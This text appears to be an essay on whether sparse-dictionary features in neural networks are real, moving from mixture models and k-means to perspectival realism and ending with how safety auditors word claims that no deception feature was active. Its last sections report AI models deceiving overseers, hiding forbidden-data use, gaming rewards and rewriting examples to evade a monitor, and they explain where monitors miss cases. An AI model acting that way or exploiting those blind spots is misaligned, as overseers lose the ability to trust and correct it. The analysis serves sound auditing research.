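$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\, \psi_{\theta_j}(x)$$

Here ψ is the shape all the components share, such as a bell curve, and $\theta_j$ gives the position and spread of component *j*. If the analyst knows the shape, a standard Bayesian analysis finds the correct *k* as the data grow.

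*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that the analysis fails to recover the true number of components if their assumed shape is even slightly wrong. Under mild conditions, the probability it assigns to any particular number, including the true one, falls to zero as the data grow. With enough data, the analysis estimates the overall distribution very accurately, but a mixture of components with the wrong shape cannot match that distribution exactly, so the analysis keeps adding components to correct ever smaller errors.

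A rough calculation shows how the amount of data affects the count. Suppose that an extra component improves the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by Δ per data point. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, accepts the component if

$$N\Delta > \frac{q}{2}\ln N$$

where *N* is the number of data points and *q* is the number of extra parameters. A bell curve on a line adds three parameters (its centre, its width and its share of the data). If Δ is 0.01, the rule accepts the extra component at about 1,000 data points. If Δ is only 0.001, it does so at about 14,000.

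Cai and colleagues saw this growth in experiments. They generated data from two components and fitted mixtures of bell curves to between 50 and 10,000 points. When the true components were bell curves, the estimated number of components settled at two. When they were Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as points were added. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. The researchers then used gene activity data from 3,008 mouse brain cells. The estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, but rose as they included more. Setting an upper limit on the number of components does not solve the problem, because the estimate then usually settles at the limit.

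The theorem applies as the amount of data grows without limit. With small samples, a more flexible shape can help. In simulations with 200 data points and two true components, *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) found that a model that assumed bell-curve errors tended to give too many components when the errors had another shape. Two models that were more flexible mostly gave the correct number.

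Another remedy is to decide how much misfit to tolerate. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, measure the misfit $D_k$ of each component separately and ignore any misfit below a tolerance ρ. For each possible number *K*, they calculate

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; D_k - \rho)$$

and choose the smallest *K* for which this sum is lowest. For mixtures, and for models in which several parts add up to give each observation, they proved that this recovers the true number as the data grow. The guarantee requires that ρ match the real misfit, and that every smaller number fit clearly worse. The true number is then a fact about the data, but an analyst can find it only if she has some idea of how wrong her model is.

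The groups can also be real even if the estimate of their number keeps growing. In the Laplace experiment, the distribution has two peaks, at −5 and 5, however many bell curves the analysis uses to describe them. But Hennig notes that for any distribution there are others with many more peaks that no amount of data could distinguish from it. An analyst can therefore gather evidence that there are at least two peaks, but can never show that there are no more.

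### Two groups, four groups, but not three

A small example shows why some numbers of clusters can be wrong even when no single number is right. Suppose data points lie on a line in four subgroups of equal size, centred at 0, 2, 10 and 12. The points in each subgroup are spread evenly up to 0.3 on either side of the centre. The subgroups then form two pairs, with a gap of 1.4 within each pair and a gap of 7.4 between the pairs.

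*k-means* places *k* centres to minimise the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre. The table shows this minimum, how many arrangements of the centres achieve it, and how long an empty stretch must be to count as a boundary if dividing the points at empty stretches is to give the same number of groups.

| *k* | Average squared distance | Equally good arrangements | Shortest boundary |
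|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.03 | 1 | more than 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1 | between 1.4 and 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1 | less than 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 4 | none |

Two groups and four groups are both correct descriptions. The points form two widely separated groups, each made up of two smaller ones, so the descriptions are compatible. Someone who insists that only one of them gives the true number has to say which gaps count as boundaries between groups, and the positions of the points on the line don't determine this.

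Three groups fit the data better than two, but getting three means dividing one pair of subgroups and leaving the other whole, although the pairs are exactly alike. Which pair k-means divides depends on small accidents of sampling, so on two samples it will divide different pairs about half the time. When it does, half the points end up in different groups, even under the best matching of the groups. With five groups, k-means has to split a subgroup that has no gap in it.

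A purpose could still make three the best choice. A company that can afford only three depots along a road with customers at these positions should build three, and it could divide either pair. But its aim is constructive in Hennig's sense, and gives it no reason to say that its customers form three groups. A purpose can therefore justify using a number without making it a correct description.

The case against three depends on the symmetry of the example. If the last subgroup were centred at 13 instead of 12, the stretch inside the right-hand pair would be 2.4 long. A rule that counts stretches longer than 2 as boundaries would then give three groups, and k-means would have only one best arrangement, so the data would have a third correct description, with three groups.

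Stability also doesn't guarantee that a number of clusters is correct. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes data with two groups, one larger than the other. If k-means always finds the best arrangement for three centres, it divides the larger group every time, although there is no boundary there. In practice, k-means can also end in a worse arrangement, depending on where its centres start. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) uses this to explain why choosing the most stable number often works when groups are well separated. With too many centres, different starts divide different groups, so the result varies. Comparing random seeds can therefore reveal a bad number of clusters, but different seeds can also give the same result because of the objective, as can happen with latents.

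### What carries over to dictionaries

The problem of the wrong shape carries over most directly from clustering to dictionaries. A mixture of bell curves needs more and more components to approximate a Laplace distribution, and a dictionary of directions needs more and more latents to approximate a circle if only one can be active at a time. In both cases the count grows because the units have the wrong shape. But the researcher sets a dictionary's width, so the number of latents grows when she demands greater accuracy, not when she adds data. Cai and colleagues' theorem also covers only mixtures. It gives a believer in atomic features a reason to worry about small errors in the assumption that activation vectors are exact sums of atoms, but it does not show that such errors would make the number of atoms impossible to find.

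Unlike a cluster, a latent can be active to different degrees. On the line with four subgroups, one latent could reconstruct every point by varying its activity, if the dictionary's constant offset were at the left end. The dictionary would then have one latent where a clustering has two or four groups. The subgroups would appear only as typical levels of that latent's activity, so a researcher who counted latents would miss them.

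Several latents can also be active at once, whereas ordinary clustering puts each point in exactly one group. A clustering needs nine groups to describe the nine coloured shapes, but a dictionary needs only six latents if two can be active together. A general latent, such as one for base64, can also be active on the same token as a more specific one.

The shares of the data in *k* clusters must add up to 100%, so the average share is 1/*k*, and a cluster can stay large as *k* grows only if the others are smaller than average. In a dictionary with 128 latents active on each input, the shares of inputs on which the latents are active can add up to 12,800%. A latent active on a tenth of all texts uses less than a thousandth of that total, which leaves plenty of room for specific latents. A general latent can therefore remain when latents for its parts are added, unlike a general cluster, which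 has to disappear when its parts become clusters. This fits the comparison by Peng and colleagues, in which k-means clusters became steadily smaller as *k* grew while wider dictionaries kept about as many broad latents as narrow ones.

Dictionary learning becomes more like clustering as fewer latents are allowed to be active. With one active latent per input, a dictionary clusters activation vectors by direction. In Dorrell's analysis, the best dictionary of unlimited width under an L1 penalty also does this. Arguments from clustering are therefore most relevant to very sparse dictionaries and to extremely wide ones trained with an L1 penalty, and less so to dictionaries in which many latents combine.

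The example on the line also suggests that looking for the correct width of a whole dictionary may be a mistake. A dictionary has one width but describes thousands of families of related features. Even if each family had only a few correct counts, as the two pairs do, a dictionary of a given width would probably divide some families and leave similar ones whole. Three centres do the same when they divide only one of two identical pairs. A perspectival realist should therefore defend particular descriptions of particular families, not everything in a dictionary of a given width. Someone who believes in atomic features can reply that this unevenness would disappear in a dictionary wide enough for every family, and the theory of clustering doesn't rule that out.

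## Whether perspectival realism collapses into instrumentalism or relativism

We can correctly describe the same points on a line as two groups or as four, because the four groups lie inside the two. A critic of perspectival realism can accept this but ask why perspectives are needed to explain it, since the points have two levels of structure and anyone can describe both. If narrow and wide dictionaries are related in the same way, an ordinary realist can say everything worth saying about them. If the two dictionaries instead support conflicting claims, it is hard to see how a perspectival realist could call all those claims true.

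### The dilemma

Different critics have argued for different parts of this dilemma. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Successful claims about one thing, made from different perspectives, either can all be true together or cannot.
2. If they can, ordinary realism about a thing with many sides explains their success, and perspectivism adds nothing.
3. If they cannot, then either each claim is true only relative to its own perspective, or some of the claims are false and succeed only as instruments.
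4. To make truth relative to a perspective is relativism, and to value false claims for their usefulness is instrumentalism.
5. Perspectival realism is therefore ordinary realism, relativism or instrumentalism under another name.

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, defends the second premise in detail. He begins with a kind of perspectivism that nobody disputes. A tall man looks small from a distance, but he has one height, which together with some optics explains how he looks from anywhere. Perspectivism becomes controversial only when it adds that all the facts we can know are perspectival, meaning true only relative to a perspective. Its defenders might think that non-perspectival facts exist but are beyond our reach, or that there are none. Giere and Paul Teller, another perspectivist, told Chakravartty that they preferred something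 like the first view.

Chakravartty argues that limited instruments do not support either claim, because a partial truth is still true. For example, a detector that responds only to charge and motion can show that charged bodies exert forces on each other, and this remains true whatever else the detector misses.

Models that seem to contradict each other are a harder case. Physicists treat water as a continuous medium to explain how waves travel through it, and as a collection of particles to explain how a chemical spreads in it. Chakravartty, building on work by Alexander Rueger, replies that such models describe *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in particular circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in saturated water, and these two facts are consistent. Water likewise behaves like a continuous medium in some circumstances and not in others. These facts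 hold from every perspective, though scientists have to set up particular circumstances to discover them. Pincock (2011), in *Modeling reality*, similarly combines pluralism about models with a modest realism by arguing that different models can present different aspects of one phenomenon. Ioannis Votsis also wrote from the realist side in *Putting Realism in Perspectivism* (2012).

Morrison's (2011) argument about nuclear models leads to instrumentalism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object, so the classical liquid drop model cannot be right about what a nucleus is, however well it predicts fission. The shell model avoids this error but does not always predict successfully. Each model accounts for only some of the evidence, so Morrison thinks their success gives us no good reason to believe any of them.

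Morrison assumes that the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model. Giere would probably reject this assumption, but someone who wants to be a realist about the nucleus cannot easily do the same. Chirimuuta replies that both critics overlook scientists' physical interaction with what they study, but training a sparse dictionary involves no such interaction.

### Massimi's replies

Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, argues that successful models contradict each other only if we also assume that a model represents a thing by matching it part for part, and that the model is true because the thing has certain essential properties. She rejects both assumptions. Against the first, she notes that her son's toy model of the Forth Bridge and a picture of the bridge on a stamp both match the real bridge part for part, but neither is a scientific model.

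She proposes that some models instead explore what is possible. Physicists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, use such models to search for particles that their standard theory does not describe. If they rule out a range of possible particles, she counts that as progress towards a true theory, even though none of those models matched anything that exists.

This reply does not transfer well to features. Massimi distinguishes exploratory models from phenomenological ones, which scientists design to fit data or phenomena they already know to exist. A sparse dictionary is closer to a phenomenological model, since researchers fit it to activation vectors they have already recorded. Many researchers also hope that its latents will match the network's features one to one, and Massimi thinks models can do without that kind of matching. Her point about essential properties is more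 useful, because two lists of features need not conflict if neither is meant to give the network's basic units.

Massimi's other reply relies on her view that justification depends on perspective but truth does not. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, which discusses her account, explains that a perspective has two roles. In the *context of use*, scientists make claims and set standards for them, such as accuracy and testability. In the *context of assessment*, they use further evidence to judge whether claims from another perspective still meet the standards they were meant to meet. A community therefore cannot make its claims true just by accepting them.

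Researchers can assess claims about features in this way. If one of them concludes from a dictionary that the model treats digits in base64 differently from letters, a colleague can check this against the model's predictions without using any dictionary. If she finds no difference, the first researcher cannot reply that the conclusion is still true for people who use his dictionary.

The reviewers of Massimi's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews object that this defence gives up the middle ground. The lawlike dependencies that make her a realist are the same from every perspective, so in their view her realism covers only the parts of her account that do not depend on perspective. An anti-realist could accept the other parts, such as how communities justify claims and group phenomena into kinds. The reviewers also point out that Massimi does not claim to have a decisive argument for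 her ontology.

Critics are right that Massimi has no special theory of truth. This makes perspectival realism less novel than its name suggests, but it doesn't show that the view is unstable. Someone might accept both ordinary truth and the claim that justification depends on perspective because both are correct, and the combination can be worth holding even if others already hold each part.

One can also hold that some facts are relative but harmless. *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* gives the example of two diners who sit opposite each other. One sees a fork to the left of a plate, and the other sees it to the right. The contradiction disappears once each adds "from where I sit". Each can also work out what the other sees, so it is a fact for both that the fork is on the right for one of them. The paper uses *epistemic perspectivism* for views that accept relative facts of this sort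 but hold that they rest entirely on absolute ones. It adds that admitting our access to the world is partial does not make someone a perspectivist, since even the strictest realists admit it.

### One base64 feature or three

"There is one base64 feature" and "there are three" conflict only if both count the same kind of thing. A perspectival realist can avoid the conflict by specifying a *grain* in each claim, just as the diners specify where they sit. Consider again the example with invented numbers, in which every base64 vector has a shared part of length 1 and one of three smaller parts of length ½. Suppose that only one latent can be active at a time, and let the grain be the largest average share of squared length that a description may leave unexplained.

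As before, one direction for all three kinds of token leaves 13.3% unexplained, and three directions leave nothing. With two directions, the best plan is to give one kind its own direction and let the other two kinds share. The kind with its own direction then has no error, and each of the others has an error of 0.125 out of 1.25. The average unexplained share is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{0.125}{1.25} \approx 6.7\%$$

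| Grain (share that may stay unexplained) | Fewest directions needed | Equally good ways to group the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% or more, but under 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 6.7% or more, but under 13.3% | 2 | 3 |
| under 6.7% | 3 | 1 |

The two claims are now that one direction is enough at a grain of 15% and that three are necessary at a grain of 5%. Both are true, and nobody needs to adopt a perspective to believe them. A realist can accept the whole table as a single description of how base64 vectors vary. Potochnik raises the possibility that a scientific claim should include its vantage point in its content, which Massimi resists. For features, including the vantage point removes the conflict, but the resulting claim is true from every vantage point, so its truth is not distinctively perspectival.

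Specifying a grain also does not make everything in a dictionary true. At a grain of 10%, the vectors need two directions, but they do not determine which two kinds of token should share one. A dictionary of that size might have one latent for digits and another for both letters and encoded text. The researcher could correctly report that two directions are necessary, but she would be wrong to conclude that the network groups letters with encoded text.

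Chakravartty also thinks that different answers can be compatible because questions about what something is, like questions about why someone did something, depend on an unstated contrast. When asked why he robbed banks, the American bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly answered that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Similarly, the shared part is what distinguishes base64 from other text, while the three smaller parts are what distinguish base64 tokens from each other. A researcher's interests determine which question she asks, but not which answer is correct.

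His account of dispositions is less helpful here. Every latent, even a misleading one, reflects the network's disposition to produce that latent when someone trains a certain autoencoder on its activations. A network with random weights has such dispositions too. If these are the facts that dictionaries reveal, then every dictionary is right, and the account cannot distinguish a feature from a by-product of training. The more useful dispositions concern what the network does by itself, such as making a second digit less likely after a single-digit token in base64.

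### When there is no hierarchy

A realist can easily accommodate the base64 example because the three directions divide up what the single direction covers. But some latents in wider dictionaries combine several latents from a narrower one, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". Error does not distinguish the six latents for colours and shapes from the nine for their combinations, so the claims must also be indexed to the number of latents that may be active at once (two for the six, one for the nine).

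Even both indices together do not determine the list. With two latents active, five directions are also enough. Three of them stand for a red, a green and a blue triangle, and the other two replace the triangle with a circle or a square:

$$\text{blue} + \text{square} = (\text{blue} + \text{triangle}) + (\text{square} - \text{triangle})$$

This dictionary has no latent for triangles in general, because the triangle is the default shape. A circle, a square or any of the three colours could be the default instead. An L1 penalty would discourage this dictionary, since a blue square would have a total activity of about 2.83 instead of 2, but a TopK limit of two active latents would not.

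A realist cannot describe the lists of five, six and nine as levels of one hierarchy, but she can still treat them as different ways of packaging the same content. According to *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, Chakravartty later defended a *pluralism about packaging*, on which scientists may group entities in different ways even at one level of analysis. The appropriate grouping depends on what they want to predict or explain. He offers this as an alternative to perspectivism because it does not make truth relative to a context.

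*Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* reports that a related approach, which treats as real only what stays the same when one equivalent description replaces another, is common in physics. The distances between objects then count as real, but the positions that a coordinate system assigns to them do not. Across the three lists, each activation vector remains the sum of a part for colour and a part for shape. The individual latents would then be like coordinates, useful for writing the vectors down but not real themselves.

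However, both approaches may treat the lists too equally, because one list may describe the network's computation better than the others. Suppose that the later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, and to squares in the same way whatever the colour. The list of six then matches the way the network computes, while the other two only match its activation vectors. Morrison's argument applies in that case, because the "blue square" latent could be as useful for prediction as the liquid drop model and still be wrong about the parts the network computes with. If the later layers instead had a separate response to each combination, the list of nine would be the better description. If they used the vectors in some other way, perhaps none of the three lists would be right. A researcher has to study the later layers to decide between these cases, and what she finds will not depend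 on which dictionary she prefers.

### What the position has to forbid

Adding a grain to the claims therefore makes them compatible, but it leaves no room for a special perspectival kind of truth. The critics are right about this, and a perspectival realist about features is an ordinary realist about truth. But ordinary realism does not imply that there is one true list of atomic features. A realist can deny that any single list is best for every purpose, so those who believe in atomic features still have to argue for their list. The perspectival position then consists only of this denial and the rule that researchers may count as real only what they could find again from other vantage points. To keep the position distinct from instrumentalism and relativism, its defenders must be willing to reject some dictionaries and some latents.

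A perspectival realist differs from an instrumentalist only if she sometimes refuses to call a useful latent real. Suppose a latent is good at detecting fraudulent emails, but no other dictionary, probe or intervention reveals anything in the network that corresponds to it. Both can keep using the latent. The instrumentalist has nothing to retract, but the perspectival realist must withdraw the claim that it describes a feature of the network. She should say only that nobody is yet entitled to call it real, since what exists in the network does not depend on what researchers can find.

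A rule about what researchers could find excludes nothing if its defender can always appeal to an untried method. The perspectival realist should therefore say in advance which vantage points ought to reveal the feature. For the fraud latent, these might include a wider dictionary trained with a different objective and a probe trained on labelled emails. If they all fail, she has to accept the negative result until she has new evidence.

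The rule must also do more than count how many dictionaries contain a latent. In the imaginary network that draws animals, a "giraffe" latent might appear in most dictionaries and serve all of an instrumentalist's purposes. But the perspectival realist has to deny that "giraffe" is a unit of the network's computation, because the later layers use only properties such as furriness and size.

To differ from a relativist, a perspectival realist must hold that some decompositions are wrong from every perspective. A relativist could say that "words beginning with S, except 'short'" is a real category within the dictionary whose S latent does not fire on "short". Given the intervention on "short", a perspectival realist has to say that the model's spelling does not follow this category, even for people who use that dictionary.

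Relativism is the smaller threat, though. *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* uses "relativism" only for views on which people cannot understand another perspective without some kind of conversion, as might happen between two cultures. Dictionaries for the same layer do not create such a barrier, because researchers can move latents from one to another.

Each of these prohibitions depends on facts that hold from every perspective, such as which directions the later layers use. The paper makes a similar point about distortion, since calling a view distorted seems to imply an undistorted standard to compare it with. A perspectival realist can therefore avoid instrumentalism and relativism only by accepting ordinary realism about the network. She would then disagree with other realists only about whether one list of features could serve every purpose, and further experiments could prove her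 wrong about that.

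## What it means to say that a network lacks a feature

A perspectival realist must withdraw her claim about a feature if the methods that ought to reveal it all fail. People who audit AI models for safety would like to draw a stronger conclusion from such failures. They want to say that a model has no feature for deception or sabotage, or at least that no such feature was active when the model did something suspicious. Such a statement can mean three things:

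- The dictionary has no latent for deception.
- The network has no feature for deception.
- No feature for deception was active in this episode.

An auditor can examine the dictionary directly, but she cares about the network, and a feature's absence from the dictionary implies neither of the claims about the network. The claims also mean different things under the different views of features.

| View | No latent in the dictionary | No feature in the network | Not active in this episode |
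|---|---|---|---|
| One true list | The feature may be too rare for this width | True or false, but hard to show without a complete list | True or false, with the latent as a fallible sign |
| Splits come from the objective | The objective may be the whole reason | True or false, but needs evidence from outside the dictionary | Needs a test of what the latent responds to |
| Perspectival realism | True of one vantage point | Needs a stated level of detail and failures from several vantage points | True or false, but one silent latent rarely justifies it |
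| Instrumentalism | This tool has no detector | Nobody has found a useful detector | The detector stayed silent |

### Boroughs without latents

Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that their widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for about 40% of the 32 London boroughs, although the model could name tens of streets in many of them.

The researchers established this by giving the model a phrase that named a concept and taking the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Nobody read through the whole dictionary, which has 12 million working latents and would take 200,000 hours at one minute each, or about a hundred years of full-time work. A borough's latent would have counted as missing if it came sixth or had a poor description. Even the claim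 that a dictionary has no latent for something therefore depends on how someone searched it.

Rarity explains many of the gaps. Templeton and colleagues counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly lower than one divided by the dictionary's number of working latents. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working latents, so the threshold was roughly one in a million tokens for the smallest and one in 12 million for the largest.

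This relationship helps show when a missing latent is evidence that the network lacks a feature. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, in which a concept present in one of every 10 million tokens occurs about 800 times. But if the relationship also holds for their model, a dictionary needs about 10 million working latents to have an even chance of including one for that concept. Their widest dictionary had 131,072, so a missing latent there would be almost no evidence that the network lacks the feature. In the widest Sonnet dictionary, the chance would be slightly better than even, and a missing latent would roughly halve the odds that the network has the feature. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect a dictionary to need about a billion working latents.

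*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, also reports that wider dictionaries generally recover more of the features researchers expect to find. But an auditor cannot easily apply the frequency rule to deception, which has no single name to count. The dictionary's training text may also differ from the text she audits. For example, the training text Templeton and colleagues used included no conversations in the format people use with Claude. A plan to tamper with a software test could be very rare in ordinary text and much more common in the work of a coding agent.

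The lack of latents for some boroughs also leaves open how the model represents them. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 that occur together in clusters and act in combination, and this happens more in narrow dictionaries. Someone who believes there is a true list of features can therefore say either that a borough's atom is too rare for the dictionary to recover or that the borough has no atom of its own.

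For the same reason, an auditor would learn less than she might hope by proving that a network has no feature for sabotage. The later layers of the imaginary network that draws animals have no unit for giraffes, but the network can still draw a giraffe. A model might likewise sabotage a task by combining ordinary features for what the user expects and how a program works.

The claim that the network has no deception feature is also probably false. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking, which they find unsurprising because the model's training text contains many stories of people betraying each other. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. An auditor mainly needs to rule out actual lying, so the claim about what was active in an episode matters most to her.

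### From silence to a rate

Suppose that an auditor has a latent for deception and that it stays silent on *n* independent samples of the model's behaviour. Let *p* be the share of samples that contain deception, and let *s* be the latent's *catch rate*, the share of those samples on which it is active. If the latent is never active without deception, the chance of complete silence is

$$(1-sp)^n$$

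The highest rate of deception that would still leave at least a 5% chance of silence is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives this limit, which holds with 95% confidence, for a million silent samples.

| Catch rate | Highest rate of deception | Cases this would allow in a billion samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
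| 90% | 3.3 in a million | 3,300 |
| 50% | 6 in a million | 6,000 |
| 20% | 15 in a million | 15,000 |

If the catch rate is zero, silence sets no limit at all.

The samples must be independent, and tokens from the same conversation are not. A million tokens from 2,000 conversations are closer to 2,000 samples than to a million, because a deceptive conversation is likely to activate the latent on many of its tokens. Even with a perfect latent, the limit is then 1.5 in a thousand conversations. The limit also applies only to the kind of conversation the auditor sampled. If the latent never activates on a million samples of recipe advice, that is no evidence about sabotage by a coding agent.

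Similar arithmetic applies to the dead latents in the Sonnet dictionaries, which did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept with a frequency of one in 10 million occurs once on average in a sample of that size, but if its occurrences are independent, there is a 37% chance that it never occurs. A perfect latent for that concept could therefore easily look dead.

### How splitting and absorption lower the catch rate

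Tian and colleagues measured a high average sensitivity, but some latents were very poor detectors. Of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret, 23 responded to at most a fifth of the new texts that resembled their known examples. Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24, so a clear meaning does not guarantee high sensitivity. The researchers also generated only ten texts for each latent, and a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.74 would still respond to all ten about 5% of the time.

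Splitting can cause a loss that sensitivity does not detect, because sensitivity is measured against a latent's own examples, not against the concept the auditor has in mind. Suppose that half of all deceptive episodes involve hiding a mistake, 30% involve insincere flattery and 20% involve bluffing. A wide dictionary has a latent for each kind, and each latent catches 90% of its own kind. An auditor who finds only the latent for hidden mistakes will catch 45% of the deception. If she finds the one for flattery too, she will catch 72%. In both cases, all three latents have a sensitivity of 0.9. Templeton and colleagues warn that some of their results might change if a dictionary grouped concepts related to dishonesty differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

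The auditor can monitor a group of latents, but each one she adds brings more false alarms. If each of 50 latents is wrongly active in one episode out of 10,000, the group could raise a false alarm in up to one episode out of 200. She could ignore weak activity to reduce false alarms, but she would then miss some real cases. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes this trade-off for a code-error latent that also responds to many things that are not errors.

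An auditor also has to know which latents belong to the group. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a model of its kind cannot do this. They found that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false answer. When they held that latent at twice its highest observed value, the model replied that it could not forget the word. An auditor who watched only latents with "deception" in their descriptions might have missed this one.

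Absorption lowers a latent's own catch rate, and lowers it more for some kinds of cases than for others. Suppose a general deception latent does not fire on forged test results because a more specific latent fires instead. In a mixed sample where forged results make up a tenth of the deception, the general latent could still catch 90% of cases. But in an audit of a coding agent, most of the deception might be forged test results, and the catch rate could be close to zero. Collecting more samples would not help, because the latent would miss these cases every time. An auditor therefore needs to measure the catch rate on known cases of the kind she is worried about.

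### Probes and the unexplained part of the activations

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between breaking a network into parts to find out what each one does, as with sparse dictionaries, and starting with a concept to find the parts that correspond to it, as with supervised probes. Since an absence claim starts with a concept, a probe might seem the natural tool for checking it. A probe also reads the whole activation vector, including whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

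The evidence on whether probes or dictionary latents work better is mixed. In their safety work, Templeton and colleagues built probes for a few case studies from the same examples they had used to find the relevant latents, subtracting the activations for examples without the concept from the activations for examples with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the latents succeeded. But these probes relied on very few examples. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, probes trained on many labelled words did better than any dictionary's latents.

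A probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong concept. Templeton and colleagues recall a debate about whether Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, represents the board along simple directions. The network represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, but the researchers who began the debate had assumed that its features would be "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here". An auditor who looks for "deception" could make a similar mistake if the model's features don't match that concept.

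A further problem is that dictionaries leave some of the variance unexplained, up to 35% for the Sonnet dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee that found notable effects from removing this unexplained part, which suggests that it is not just harmless noise. At 35%, it could also contain 35 features that each account for 1% of the variance.

A dictionary that explains nearly all of a network's activations could still lack a rare feature. Suppose that a feature is active on one token in 10 million and accounts for a tenth of the activation vector's squared length there. If all tokens have vectors of similar length, leaving the feature out increases the unexplained share of the total squared length by only one part in a hundred million. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the average reconstruction error whether the dictionary includes this feature. She could instead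 use labelled cases of deception to train a probe on the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained. If the probe detected new cases of deception, the dictionary would have left out information that she needs.

Greenspan and colleagues want future methods to guarantee a limit on how much the fine detail a description omits can influence the network, or at least to indicate when researchers can safely ignore that detail. With such a guarantee, an auditor would not need to find every latent, because she would know the missing detail could not matter much.

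### Negative findings in system cards

Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability tools in these tests. Its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the company's "practical tools for investigating model behavior". An instrumentalist could accept that description, because it does not claim that the features form a true list.

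The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It then used the answer and widened its stated uncertainty to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports a negative finding about the original search: "no concerning features were active, suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

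The word "suggesting" is appropriately cautious. The finding has some support, because latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active later in the same episode. This shows that the dictionary had relevant latents that could respond in this setting. But they responded after the model had seen the answer, and an intention to find the answer might activate different latents.

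How much the silence shows depends on the catch rate. Suppose that the relevant latents would be active in 90% of deliberate searches and 1% of accidental ones. Silence then multiplies the odds of a deliberate search by

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.01} \approx 0.10$$

An auditor who began with a 20% suspicion would lower it to about 2.5%, or to about 11% if the latents caught only half of deliberate searches. Anthropic does not give a catch rate with the finding.

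A catch rate measured on one version of the model may not apply to the next. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, the company trained the dictionary on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a single snapshot from the later stages of training. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during those stages.

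Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognised when it was being tested. It used a tool that summarises activation vectors in words, and found that 83.0% of the model's turns in simulated audits showed no sign of this awareness, spoken or unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness. The method may have missed some cases. If it caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, about 15% of turns would involve awareness, even without counting the ambiguous ones. Anthropic also applied the method to about 2,700 turns from its staff's own use of the model, and only seven showed unspoken awareness. This suggests that false alarms are rare in ordinary use, but it does not show how many cases the method misses. A probe for the same awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal summaries.

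A separate Anthropic risk report on Mythos Preview offers a better model for absence claims, although it concerns a system that monitors training transcripts, not a sparse dictionary. Anthropic tested this monitor on realistic examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic also described the kinds it missed, such as doing only the part of a task that the scoring covers. When Mythos Preview rewrote previously detected examples over several rounds to avoid the monitor, about 40% fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic concluded that it "cannot rule out" misalignment that this kind of monitoring would miss.

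### Wording an absence claim

An auditor can do the same for a dictionary by collecting known cases, measuring how many the latents catch and reporting the result alongside the silence. She also has to describe the vantage point. A believer in a true list would read its width as a limit on what the dictionary could have found, while an instrumentalist would treat the whole statement as a detector's test record. A perspectival realist would also want results from other vantage points before she concluded that the feature was inactive. With invented numbers, the statement might read as follows:

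> The auditors drew one million coding sessions independently and at random from last month's use of this version of the model. They chose 40 latents for sabotage in advance, and none of them rose above its threshold in any session. The dictionary covers one middle layer and has 34 million latents, of which 12 million are working and about 300 are active on an average token. It was trained on web text and coding sessions, and it leaves 35% of the variance unexplained. At least one of the 40 latents responded in 50 of 100 known cases of sabotage in similar sessions. If the latents catch the same share of real cases, sabotage of these kinds occurs in fewer than about 6 in a million such sessions, with 95% confidence. This result does not show that the model lacks a feature for sabotage or is incapable of it.
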